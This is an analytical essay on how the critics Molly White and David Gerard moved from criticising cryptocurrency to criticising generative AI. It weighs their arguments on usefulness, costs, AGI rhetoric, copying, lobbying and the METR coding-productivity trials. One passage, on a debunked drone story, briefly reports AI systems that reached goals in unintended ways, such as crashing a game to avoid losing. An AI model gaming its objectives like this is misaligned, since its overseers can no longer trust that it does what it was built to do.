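# Molly White, David Gerard and the move from crypto criticism to AI criticism

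## From criticising crypto to criticising AI

Molly White and David Gerard are technology critics who became known for documenting the frauds and failures of the cryptocurrency industry. Both turned their criticism to generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. White, born in 1993, is an American software engineer. Gerard, born in 1967, is an Australian living in east London who worked as a system administrator. Both have also volunteered as Wikipedia editors for years. White thinks AI tools are somewhat useful but that their drawbacks outweigh the benefits, while Gerard thinks AI repeats the crypto scheme, often with the same people selling it.

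### Crypto and web3

A cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank behind it. Its record of who owns what is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly and no central party owns. In a talk, White showed one as a table of three timestamped transfers: 5 tokens from Alice to Bob, 2 from Bob to Charlie, and 1 from Alice to Charlie. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, relies on "miners", people who run computers that compete to add the next batch of transfers and who collect new coins when they win. Mining uses a great deal of electricity. Ethereum, another large blockchain, gave it up in September 2022.

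"Web3" was the marketing name for an internet rebuilt on these ledgers. Gavin Wood, a co-founder of Ethereum, coined the term in its blockchain sense in 2014, and investors took it up in 2021. The name implied that web3 would succeed Web2, the web of social networks and other sites where users post things themselves. In web3, users would hold tokens in the services they use. White objected in a Current Affairs interview, *Are Web3 and Crypto Just a "Grift Pouring Lighter Fluid on Our Already-Smoldering Planet"?* (2022), that the numbering made Web2 sound like the old way of doing things, when it was simply the internet everyone was using. The best-known web3 product was the non-fungible token, or NFT, a blockchain entry sold as proof of owning a digital item such as a picture.

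### White's log

White started the website Web3 Is Going Just Great in December 2021. She told Joel Khalili of *Wired* (2023, *Fraud Tracker*) that press coverage of crypto had frustrated her because it focused on people who got rich and neglected people who got robbed. She wrote the code herself as a side project to "entertain me and me alone", but Fortune (2022) reported about 800,000 page views by the end of March 2022. In *Issue 0* of her newsletter, White counted more than 750 entries and 100,000 Twitter followers by that summer.

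White's *Web3 Is Going Just Great* is a timeline of crypto failures, with the newest at the top. A typical entry is dated 10 June 2024 and headlined "UwU Lend suffers almost $20 million hack", with a short account below. UwU Lend was a "decentralised finance" lender, meaning that software on a blockchain took the deposits and made the loans without a bank. Readers can filter the timeline by theme, technology or blockchain, and a running total called the Grift Counter shows how much money people have lost. In September 2023, Khalili found it above $67 billion. The site's jokes are mostly outside the entries, as in the assurance under its name that web3 "is definitely not an enormous grift".

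White had done something like this before. She wrote Wikipedia articles as a teenager and later served for several years on its Arbitration Committee, the volunteer panel that settles the site's worst disputes. In 2016 she built a website to expose organisational problems at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. In 2022 she started the discussion that led the Foundation to refuse crypto donations.

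White left her software job in May 2022, expecting a few months of novels and dog walks. That summer she launched a newsletter called Whitespace, which she later renamed Citation Needed, after the tag that Wikipedia editors attach to unsupported claims. In *Citation Needed has a new home*, White announced in January 2024 that she had left the publishing platform Substack because it would not remove Nazi newsletters. She still writes the newsletter alone.

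### Gerard's book and blog

Gerard was writing about crypto well before the web3 boom. He published *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* in 2017 and has kept up a news blog of the same name. The book covers Bitcoin's economics, coin offerings and "smart contracts" (programs that run on a blockchain). One of the extracts on Gerard's site, about a song by the musician Imogen Heap, is titled "Imogen Heap: 'Tiny Human'. Total sales: $133.20". Gerard's *About the author* page says his old job partly involved tracking exciting new technologies and advising against the bad ones, and the book does much the same. His second book, *Libra Shrugged* (2020), covers Facebook's attempt to launch a currency.

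A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars recommend work to each other, praised the book's thorough research and called it one of the most cited take-downs of the technology. David Rosenthal, a retired engineer who writes DSHR's Blog, recommended it in *Techno-hype part 2* (2017) as "massively sourced". He added that system administrators tend to be realistic about new technology because they are called at midnight when it breaks.

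Gerard wrote much of his later crypto work with Amy Castor, a journalist who also covers crypto. They share bylines, post on both their sites and ask for money separately.

### How they work

Both critics publish evidence alongside their accusations. White, who describes herself as her newsletter's entire research team, reads American campaign finance filings at the Federal Election Commission. Her notes also list court papers by date, including notices of appeal, letter motions and orders. In their first article on AI, Castor and Gerard named a source in brackets after most of their stories. When they described two lawyers who filed a brief full of precedents invented by ChatGPT, they linked to the judge's order as well as the newspaper report. They also added a correction at the foot of the article after getting a detail wrong about a Texas professor who used ChatGPT to accuse his students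 of cheating.

Gerard has kept the habit. In April 2026, the shoe company Allbirds announced a move into AI computing, and its share price rose 580%. For his *Pivot to AI* episode on the move, Gerard listed two of Allbirds' announcements alongside the 2017 filing in which Long Island Iced Tea Corp. told regulators it was becoming Long Blockchain Corp.

The method has two weaknesses. First, a list of failures cannot give a failure rate, because it omits projects that run as intended. White is open about the site's slant. Casey Newton, a technology journalist who interviewed her for *Why you can't rebuild Wikipedia with crypto*, quoted the site's admission of "a strong bias against web3" but still found her write-ups "almost clinical" and usable by open-minded readers. Second, a linked claim is only as reliable as its source. In September 2023, Castor and Gerard (2023) relied on a blog post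 and an archived tweet to claim that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was really eight copies of its predecessor GPT-3 "in a trenchcoat", and concluded that the technology's progress was slowing.

Readers fund both writers' work. White's newsletter is free, with voluntary subscriptions, and she refuses sponsored posts. Before she launched it, she had accepted a total of $477, towards hosting. Gerard offers memberships on the funding site Patreon from $5 a month to a $100 corporate rate, sells mugs and shirts, and states that he holds no cryptocurrency. Reader funding keeps both of them financially independent of the companies they write about. It also makes them depend on people who subscribed to read bad news about those companies, which puts some pressure on them, though less than company money would.

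### Their record on crypto

Much of what White and Gerard had warned about happened. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a year later a New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Trade in NFTs shrank to a small fraction of its peak. Gerard since 2017 and White since 2021 had described many smaller cases of the same pattern, in which people with a persuasive story held customers' money under few controls.

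The industry survived, though. Bitcoin reached record prices in 2024 and again in 2025. In July 2025 the industry's lobbyists won a political victory when the United States enacted the GENIUS Act, which gave stablecoins federal rules and a legal footing. Stablecoins are tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually a dollar. White had expected a political contest. In 2022 she was a lead signatory of a letter urging responsible policy on financial technology, advised federal officials, and prepared to speak at a sceptics' conference meant to counter the industry's well-funded lobbying.

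How much this counts against the critics depends on what they had claimed. White objects that blockchains suit things she does not want more of, such as gambling on token prices and irreversible payments, but she has never claimed they are useless. An industry built on those uses can last a long time without proving her wrong. This counts more against Castor and Gerard, who wrote off Bitcoin mining in September 2023, saying that as far as they could tell the miners' only plan had been to take foolish investors' money and then go bankrupt. Bitcoin passed its old record price six months later. The critics were reliable on particular frauds but much less so on how long the industry as a whole could keep going.

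### The turn to AI

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or video from a prompt, usually a typed request. Those that write text run on large language models (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, until it responds usefully to requests. It composes a reply piece by piece, and a fluent reply can be false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination".

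Castor and Gerard published their first AI article, "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI", on 3 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. They explained that crypto news was slow and that half the crypto business was moving to AI anyway. In the opening lines, they described AI as the same grift, frequently involving the same grifters. They ended by promising to return to crypto next time. A second AI article followed on 12 September, and Gerard's index lists two more on 18 and 21 November, the week in which OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to take him back.

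White took almost a year longer. In April 2024 she explained the delay in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, her first long essay on the subject. After years spent on a field that was nearly all hype, she distrusted her urge to assume that the next one was the same. Ethical objections at first kept her from trying the tools, and when she did, the results were so poor that she privately wrote them off. She later went back, learned to prompt them properly, used them for proofreading and code, and reached the mixed verdict she has become known for.

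Two months later, Gerard gave his sideline its own site, Pivot to AI, which went up on 22 June 2024. He announced it on his crypto blog on 24 June with the pitch "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI". By the spring of 2025 he was also recording the posts as videos and podcast episodes, most of them under eight minutes. In June 2025 he was releasing one every day, including weekends. His podcast feed held 217 episodes in October 2025 and 333 by April 2026, when he was promising one "every weekday". Pivot to AI was still going in June 2026, with an episode about a video-game engine whose makers were adopting AI and wanted to bring back NFTs.

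The project began as a partnership and is now Gerard's own. In October 2024 the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian introduced Gerard, his guest, as the site's co-editor. By April 2026 the podcast named Gerard as the site's only author.

### Who is linked to whom

The documented connections between critics of crypto and AI are narrower than a movement, though the critics often sound alike. Castor and Gerard write together. Gerard openly acknowledged White's site as a model by borrowing its name to explain his own, but that is not a collaboration. In 2022, White organised a collaboration of about fifteen crypto researchers and critics to show where press coverage had been irresponsible.

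In June 2023, Castor and Gerard cited Anil Dash, a technologist and longtime blogger, for observing that venture capitalists were using the same playbook for AI as for crypto. White also follows his blog: his name is in the list of feeds she asked ChatGPT to convert in one of her coding tests. In her April 2024 essay, she also refers readers to people outside the critics' circle, including Simon Willison, an open-source developer who documents how language models have made him more ambitious in his projects.

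Several critics cite Ed Zitron on the finances of AI companies. Zitron writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and expects the AI boom to end in a crash. Gerard lists Zitron's articles among his sources in the episode notes collected in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*. Rosenthal, the blogger who had recommended Gerard's book eight years earlier, quoted Zitron at length on the troubles of the coding company Cursor in *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), and was still collecting signs of a crash in *Portents Of Doom* (2026). In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow used Zitron's argument that each new customer adds to an AI company's losses. Doctorow also listed crypto, NFTs and AI together as stories that large technology firms tell investors when their old markets stop growing.

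These writers also share some sources. Doctorow's article of 27 September 2025 and Gerard's episode on the AI bubble, released a day later, relied on the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation and the same estimate by the consultancy Bain of the revenue the industry would need. Gerard, Rosenthal and Doctorow agree that AI companies cannot cover their costs, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

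## Molly White's view that AI is somewhat useful but not worth its costs

White begins her April 2024 essay by saying that people who know her crypto work are surprised to hear her call generative AI useful, and that she was a little surprised herself. She tried the tools, found several jobs they did well, asked whether those jobs needed doing, and weighed the remaining uses against the harm of building and running the models. Her verdict is mostly about generative AI and language models, and largely excludes older kinds of machine learning, including those in many ordinary proofreading programs.

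### The comparison with blockchains

Blockchain designers accept slow and expensive transactions in return for a few special properties, such as letting parties who distrust each other coordinate. White says that once blockchains became fashionable, people used them where nobody needed those properties and got only the drawbacks. She finds her feelings about AI "actually pretty similar". In her view, both technologies do a poor job of much of what people try to do with them, neither can do what its makers say it will one day do, and many of the things each is suited to may not be very beneficial. She considers AI tools more broadly useful than blockchains but calls their costs "similarly monstrous".

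White is comparing two balances of use and cost here, which is a milder charge than Gerard's.

She also has a tactical reason for conceding that the tools work. She thinks that when a critic calls AI worthless, readers who have found it useful notice that this doesn't match their experience and take the rest of the criticism less seriously. The blogger Aredridel (2026) makes the same argument in *The AI hater's guide to code with LLMs (The Overview)*, judging LLMs a net negative for humanity but warning fellow activists that few people will believe them if they pretend the tools are useless. White offers no evidence about how readers react, but as more people use chatbots, more of them can check for themselves whether chatbots are useless.

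### What she tested

White gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a draft of her newsletter and asked it to list errors without rewriting anything. It returned eight points. Four were mistakes she had made, including the phrase "Committee on Committee on Banking" and a count of 11 new entries on Web3 Is Going Just Great where the draft listed seven. A fifth was a real error in a passage she was quoting. She counted the other three as false alarms. In one of them, Claude marked five dates in 2024 as likely typos for 2023, although she was writing in April 2024 and the dates were right. She does not say how many errors Claude missed, so the test doesn't show how thorough it was. She adds that conventional proofreading software works well and doesn't invent mistakes, which she found ChatGPT especially prone to do.

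White found AI more useful for coding. She wanted a page on her website listing the blogs she follows, but her feed reader had exported the list as OPML and she needed JSON. ChatGPT wrote a short Python script to convert it, and the script ran after she changed only the file path. She also liked Copilot, a GitHub assistant that suggests code as the programmer types. It was good at small tasks she would otherwise have had to look up, such as database queries, and at the repetitive parts of software tests.

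Copilot did badly when White was writing a Chrome extension, a small program that adds a feature to the browser. It kept suggesting code that looked plausible but did not work. It laid out the project in an outdated format and made up style names that resembled those in Bootstrap, a popular library for designing web pages. She turned it off. She also tried a request from Microsoft's Super Bowl advertisement, "Write code for my 3D open world game". Copilot replied that this was too complex for a single response and offered a few lines that move a player around with the keyboard.

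White tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini as writing tools, using a range of prompts, some of them detailed, and tried hard to get prose that sounded normal. The results, which she published in a spreadsheet, appalled her. When she asked the models to sound like her, or at least less like chatbots, the results sounded like a teacher trying to be cool. It reminded her of the sugary voice she and her colleagues used on customers when she waited tables. She also believes that an LLM cannot have a new idea because it only recombines other people's. She infers this from how the models work, and her samples don't test it.

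White compares using these tools to delegating to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. An experienced developer can get something out of them, but they cannot replace that developer, and she would not trust them with anything important because they hallucinate. One programmer trying her own tasks cannot measure the benefit to everyone, but a single working script is enough to show that there is some benefit. She also gives other people's examples, including Sumana Harihareswara, who uses speech recognition to subtitle her talks, and people who use AI to revise their professional messages in a second language.

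### Whether the benefits justify the costs

Before turning to AI's costs, White asks whether people wanted the work it does acceptably. If a summary is all anyone needs from a meeting, she suggests, an email might have been enough. An email that one person generates and another has software read perhaps didn't need to be sent. Much of the other output is filler for search engines, online shops and review pages. She grants that websites rewarded such junk long before ChatGPT, but blames the new tools for producing it faster and in greater quantity.

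This step considerably reduces the benefits, but not those in White's own best examples. She wanted the page of blogs, and Harihareswara's viewers presumably want the subtitles, so those benefits still count in full.

On the other side she puts electricity and water, and then "ghost labor", the work of badly paid contractors who label data and screen out disturbing material, sometimes at serious cost to their mental health. Developers copy their training data from almost anywhere, regardless of copyright or consent. Managers who believe the marketing replace workers with systems that often can't do the job. She wonders whether she herself should pay a human proofreader, even though she never planned to hire one. Last comes abuse: deepfakes, sexual harassment, workplace surveillance and biased policing. (Some of these involve other kinds of AI, as she says herself.)

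White puts no figures on these harms, but a planned complex in Ohio gives a sense of the electricity demand. MINT Lab's *Regulation, Institutions, and Political Economy* (2026) summarises a report by the journalist Jael Holzman on the complex, PORTS-Pike, which would have a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus and a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant. At full load, the campus would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much electricity as Belgium. Most of the complex is still only planned, and the first phase, of 800 megawatts, is due to enter service in 2028.

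A defender of the tools can answer that people should judge each use separately. Subtitles for a talk and search-engine spam may come from similar software without deserving the same verdict. Each use can also come to require fewer resources. Willison (2026), whose coding experiments White had cited, had a 20-gigabyte model search a program's source code. It did this easily on his own machine, because a model that size doesn't need a data centre to answer a request.

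The reply is strongest on electricity, but only on the amount used per request. Total consumption can still rise if each answer uses less but people ask for far more of them, and anyone planning a complex like PORTS-Pike expects that. More efficient answers also don't raise the pay of the people who labelled the data. Abuse probably gets easier when a capable model can run on a home computer.

White concludes that nobody can build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a tool that is "kind of useful", and that modest usefulness cannot excuse exploitation and environmental damage. Better models could overturn the commercial claim, since it depends on how useful the tool is. They would do less to weaken the moral claim, because a company could pay its data workers properly and still sell the same chatbot. Several of the harms she describes come from how companies choose to build the tools. Taken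 that way, her argument is a better case for making companies build differently than for giving the tools up. White herself says she would welcome an industry that made incrementally useful things and was honest about them.

Others now argue that AI is not worth its costs, but without White's concession that it is somewhat useful. In November 2026 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, said in a podcast passage quoted by Willison that the costs are too high and "the benefits are not real". One good use is enough to refute that claim as stated, but not White's argument, which already allows for good uses.

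### Why future catastrophe is not on her list

Every harm White counts against AI is one she thinks it is already causing. In *Effective obfuscation*, an essay published in Citation Needed in November 2023, just after Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI, she had explained why she distrusts talk of larger, later dangers. Some commentators were describing the affair as a fight between effective altruism and effective accelerationism. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and many of them think advanced AI could threaten humanity. Effective accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible because they think the possible gains far outweigh the risks.

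White argues that effective altruism and accelerationism both let rich people justify what they already wanted to do. Effective altruists often advise talented students to take very well-paid jobs and give money away, and she points out that this reasoning can excuse working for a weapons maker or, at the extreme, committing fraud. She cites Bankman-Fried as an example. She also mentions the £15 million that prominent effective altruists spent on a manor in Oxford for conferences. Her accelerationist example is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had bet heavily on crypto. In a manifesto that October, he treated people who would slow AI down as little better than murderers. White thinks he misses the days when nobody questioned technology founders.

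White argues that both camps assume AGI is close. While the public argues over whether AI will kill everyone or cure every disease, it pays less attention to underpaid data workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights, which suits the companies. She would rather people listened to researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, who work on the harms of existing systems. Doctorow (2023), in *The real AI fight*, likewise wrote that the two camps agreed about "something genuinely stupid", and tagged his post with her name.

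The essay is stronger on motives than on the risk itself. A belief can be true even if it is convenient for the people who hold it, and a call to slow AI down is not obviously convenient for a company that sells it, though White notes that effective altruists still want to develop AGI. She also defines AGI as "truly sentient", but most warnings about advanced AI concern what a system could do and don't require it to feel anything. She is fair about people, conceding that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, and noting that most people who care about responsible AI don't belong to the movement.

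### Copying, reconsidered

In March 2025 White returned to one of the costs on her list, the copying of other people's work. *Wait, not like that* is about people who publish work under free licences, which let anyone reuse it on stated terms, and then dislike how someone uses it. For example, a Wikipedia editor might find their article for sale as an e-book, or a photographer might find their picture in an NFT collection. AI training is the latest case. White sympathises with these people, but thinks the usual remedies would wreck what they set out to build.

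No licence can forbid every unwelcome use and still leave the work free. Stricter terms may not help anyway, because AI companies have also trained on work with all rights reserved. American courts may decide that such training is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and White says it is "probably best" if they do. Paywalls and tests that check for humans keep out poor and disabled readers as well as bots. White sees no harm in a child learning from ChatGPT something that a Wikipedia editor wrote.

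White worries that AI companies will starve the projects they copy from. Their bots load Wikipedia's servers and take up its engineers' time. Their chatbots mostly answer without crediting Wikipedia, so fewer people visit the site, where some might have become editors or donors. White calls this relationship "vampiric" and also thinks it is foolish, since the companies will need new text to train later models. She wants them to credit their sources and pay for the load they cause. Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for heavy users of Wikipedia's data, already charges on that basis.

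This is a change from April 2024, when she listed copying without consent as a harm in itself. A year later she was willing to accept much of the copying if the companies gave something back. That demand is easier to meet, but it is hard to make the companies meet it. White hopes for union-style collective bargaining, but a union can withhold its members' work, and Wikipedia's editors have already given theirs away. Wikimedia Enterprise avoids this problem because it sells a better connection, which it can withhold.

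Some supporters of open access oppose charging AI companies. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *What AI Asks of Open Access* (2026), Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance thinks libraries and archives defeat their own purpose and betray their values when they demand control and compensation. White asks for less than the institutions he criticises, because she wants AI companies to pay for running the servers but not for the knowledge. Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026) is closer to her position. Its author, a lawyer who once campaigned for open licensing, now thinks the movement undervalued boundaries on reuse.

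### Her writing in 2026

White still writes mainly about crypto, as *Issue 111* (2026), her newsletter's October roundup, shows. Her writing about AI in 2026 was mostly about money in politics. In the middle of the year, she announced in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that she had extended her tracker of crypto's election spending to AI companies. The two industries share methods and people. Josh Vlasto, the spokesman for the crypto industry's main election fund, Fairshake, also runs Leading the Future, a fund backed by OpenAI and by Andreessen's firm. Both funds are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

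Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) supports White's account of the pattern. It found that AI donors had given over $180 million and were closely following crypto's example. White's *Tech Influence Watch* later showed $526.6 million in contributions from the two industries, but she notes on the site that this includes ordinary party donations from people with large crypto or AI interests. Much of that money may have had little to do with AI policy.

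After the November elections, White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. She also calculated that most of the money spent in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

In the launch essay, White also says that companies take the profits while the public bears the harm, including from data centres that strain local power grids over residents' objections. She is also suspicious of safety talk from Anthropic, which backed a pro-regulation congressional candidate in New York while Leading the Future spent $6.3 million against him. White says such efforts often serve to handicap competitors, but she gives no example of a rule that would burden Anthropic's rivals without burdening Anthropic.

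None of this is a new verdict on the tools. White still promises readers that she does not use AI to generate the newsletter's writing or images, except in marked examples, which allows the proofreading and coding she found useful in 2024. Her account of the costs now includes political power, but the launch essay does not revisit whether the tools are useful. Her detailed evidence on usefulness is still the tests from April 2024, when Copilot could not build a browser extension. By November 2026, coding agents were making most of the changes to Willison's own projects.

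## David Gerard's view that AI repeats the crypto scheme

Gerard and Castor's first AI article, from June 2023, contains most of the case against AI that Gerard still makes. The article mixes jokes and news items with several claims that each need different evidence. They say that "AI" is a marketing label, that crypto's investors have moved into AI, that chatbots have no notion of truth, and that investors want AI so they can treat workers worse. In much of the second half, they argue that warnings about human extinction are a sales pitch.

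### The label and the people selling it

Castor and Gerard say there is no such thing as artificial intelligence. Since the 1950s, they write, people have used the term for expert systems, Siri, Google Translate, language models and much else, which have nothing in common except the marketing. They compare the term to "Web3". This is a fair warning about salespeople who use one kind of AI's success to sell another, but it doesn't help a buyer judge whether a particular product works, and Google Translate, which is on their list, does work.

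A reader who used computer vision at work made a similar objection in the comments, calling the comparison with blockchains "a bit unfair" because AI did useful things, while anything that used a blockchain would run better without it. The person who replied, apparently one of the authors, agreed that there was "interesting stuff that works" and wished people would call it what it actually was.

Castor and Gerard list companies and executives to show that the same people were involved in both crypto and AI. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which had published and later deleted a glowing profile of Bankman-Fried, had devoted its home page to AI. Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, had broadened its focus to include AI. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, said that AI and blockchains were made for each other. Altman is their best example, because he was running OpenAI while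 promoting Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency whose users sign up by having their eyes scanned.

The investors do overlap, but venture capitalists go wherever they expect growth, and Sequoia had backed Apple and Google long before FTX. A shared investor is a reason to check the sales pitch. To prove a grift, Castor and Gerard would also need to show that the sellers know the pitch is false, and they admit it isn't clear whether the investors believe what they say about ChatGPT.

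### Chatbots and cheap labour

Castor and Gerard call ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". It produces words that are statistically likely to follow the earlier ones, and they say it cannot tell whether the result is true. They dislike the word "hallucination" because the model produces correct and false answers in the same way.

Their best illustration is the Texas professor who asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays and gave them zero when the answer was that it might have. One student then asked it about the professor's doctoral thesis and got the same answer. The university reversed the marks. The lawyers who filed precedents invented by ChatGPT had made the same mistake, despite decades of experience, and the judge ordered them to explain why he should not punish them.

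Even so, Castor and Gerard concede that the technology "is interesting and does things", and that it would cause less trouble if its output were less plausible. They say that code from Copilot "frequently works", but complain that it copies other people's programs and introduces security holes. The concession weakens the comparison with crypto, where a token could sell very well without doing anything. The autocomplete description is a good reason to check a chatbot's answers, but it can't be used to work out how often they will be wrong or how much better a larger model will be. Castor and Gerard still predicted that more data would not make an autocomplete start thinking like a person.

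They say venture capitalists' real aim with AI is to treat workers badly. Executives at the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its helpline workers with a chatbot called Tessa four days after the workers unionised. The charity backed down after Tessa gave harmful advice. Hollywood's screenwriters, who were on strike at the time, expected studios to have a chatbot write a bad script and then pay writers less to fix it.

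The screenwriters' example explains how AI could threaten jobs even if it is unreliable, since an employer can use a poor substitute to push wages down. Both cases are good evidence that some managers use AI this way, but weaker evidence about why investors fund it. Castor and Gerard also write that investors fund AI art only to avoid paying artists, but they offer no evidence that this is the only reason.

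### The case against the AGI narrative

Before ChatGPT existed, Gerard was already interested in the people who warn about AI. Many of them gather around LessWrong, a website founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks a superintelligent AI will probably destroy humanity. In *Ineffective altruism* (2023), published four months before the first AI article, Gerard says he wrote most of the article on "Roko's basilisk" for RationalWiki, a sceptical wiki. In this thought experiment, a benevolent future AI is obliged to torture simulations of people who gave too little money to help create it. Gerard also credits Elizabeth Sandifer, who wrote the book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, with getting him to start *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*.

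In his post about FTX, Gerard traces funding links between crypto and AI risk. He reports that the investor Peter Thiel substantially funded Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2016, and that its largest individual donor in the years before the post was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Bankman-Fried and his colleague Caroline Ellison belonged to the same subculture. Gerard thinks LessWrong's users more or less took over effective altruism, and he calls FTX's dealings with the movement "affinity fraud", in which a con man wins people's trust by being one of them. Though he jokes about effective altruists, he says many are sincerely working hard to improve the world, and that Bankman-Fried cheated them as badly as he cheated FTX's creditors.

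In June, Castor and Gerard applied this to AI companies. Their main example was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They describe the centre as a group of Yudkowsky's followers and say it got about 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Castor and Gerard say Altman had largely funded Moskovitz's later company, Asana. They conclude that the statement came from "the same small group of tech funders".

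Altman had also testified to a US Senate subcommittee that month. As Castor and Gerard retell it, he told the senators that his product endangered the human race and asked them to license large providers such as OpenAI. Around the same time, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe if he disliked the European Union's rules. Castor and Gerard think the warning makes his product sound powerful and that licences would protect him from competitors. They joke that nobody should take him at his word and shut OpenAI down. Like White, they think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The harms they list include climate change, worse working conditions and worse products.

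They also use a story that was debunked that week. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a conference that a simulated drone, which earned points for destroying missile sites, killed its operator for repeatedly calling off attacks. News outlets ran the story, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, clarified that Hamilton had been describing a thought experiment. Vice changed its headline and added three corrections.

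Castor and Gerard were right that reporters had been too eager to believe the false drone story. They also asked why anyone would program an AI that way, and the reader who worked with computer vision had an answer. The kind of failure the story described does happen. Researchers keep lists of systems that reached their goals in ways nobody intended, including one that learned to crash a computer game to avoid losing.

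### Who signed the statement, and why it matters

Many of the people who signed the statement, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, did have something to sell. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, the more than 350 signatories were all executives, researchers or engineers working in AI.

Other signatories are harder to explain this way. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names academics who wrote the standard textbooks and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's models, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. All three winners signed as university professors, though Hinton had only just left Google. The list gives people's jobs but not their shareholdings, so some of them may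 have had money in AI. But having a stake in AI did not reliably lead people to sign. Yann LeCun, who shared his Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, worked for Meta, which was building its own models. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* points out that he did not sign.

The list also includes Bill McKibben, one of America's best-known climate campaigners, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Whatever effect the statement had on public attention, neither man is likely to have joined a plan to make people forget about climate change.

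Yudkowsky is the hardest case for the marketing theory. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres, which would ruin OpenAI and its competitors. Castor and Gerard say that he is "completely sincere", so their marketing charge applies mainly to executives like Altman. The charge is more plausible in Altman's case because he asked for rules that could have helped his company.

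Knowing who funds a claim doesn't show whether it is true, and neither do White's suspicions about motives. Castor and Gerard concede that an AI takeover is "not impossible" and say only that current technology is "not within a million miles" of it. Their real disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which information about donors can't settle.

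### The METR trial

On 11 July 2025, Gerard released an episode titled "AI coders think they're 20% faster, but they're actually 19% slower". It was about a trial that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had announced the day before.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on those projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed jobs their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that job. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor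 with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

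Both numbers in Gerard's headline are correct, but it omits who the coders were. They knew their projects very well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for changes. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The estimated slowdown is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Four of the 16 programmers were faster with AI, and one of them, Quentin Anthony, cut his time by 38%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for the usual variation between trials and estimated a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown.

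The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed is more useful outside this group. People who say AI saves them time may be wrong, including White, who likes Copilot based on her own impressions. Gerard's show notes link to an earlier episode comparing prompting to a gambling addiction. The trial suggests a more ordinary possibility. Some programmers said working with AI took less effort, which could make slow work feel quick.

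### What METR found next

Gerard gave the episode the tagline "so much better with this month's model, bro", mocking people who answer every bad result by promising that a newer model will fix it. METR's later research gives their claim some support.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. The trial was also hampered because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put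 people off too. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are likely too low, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

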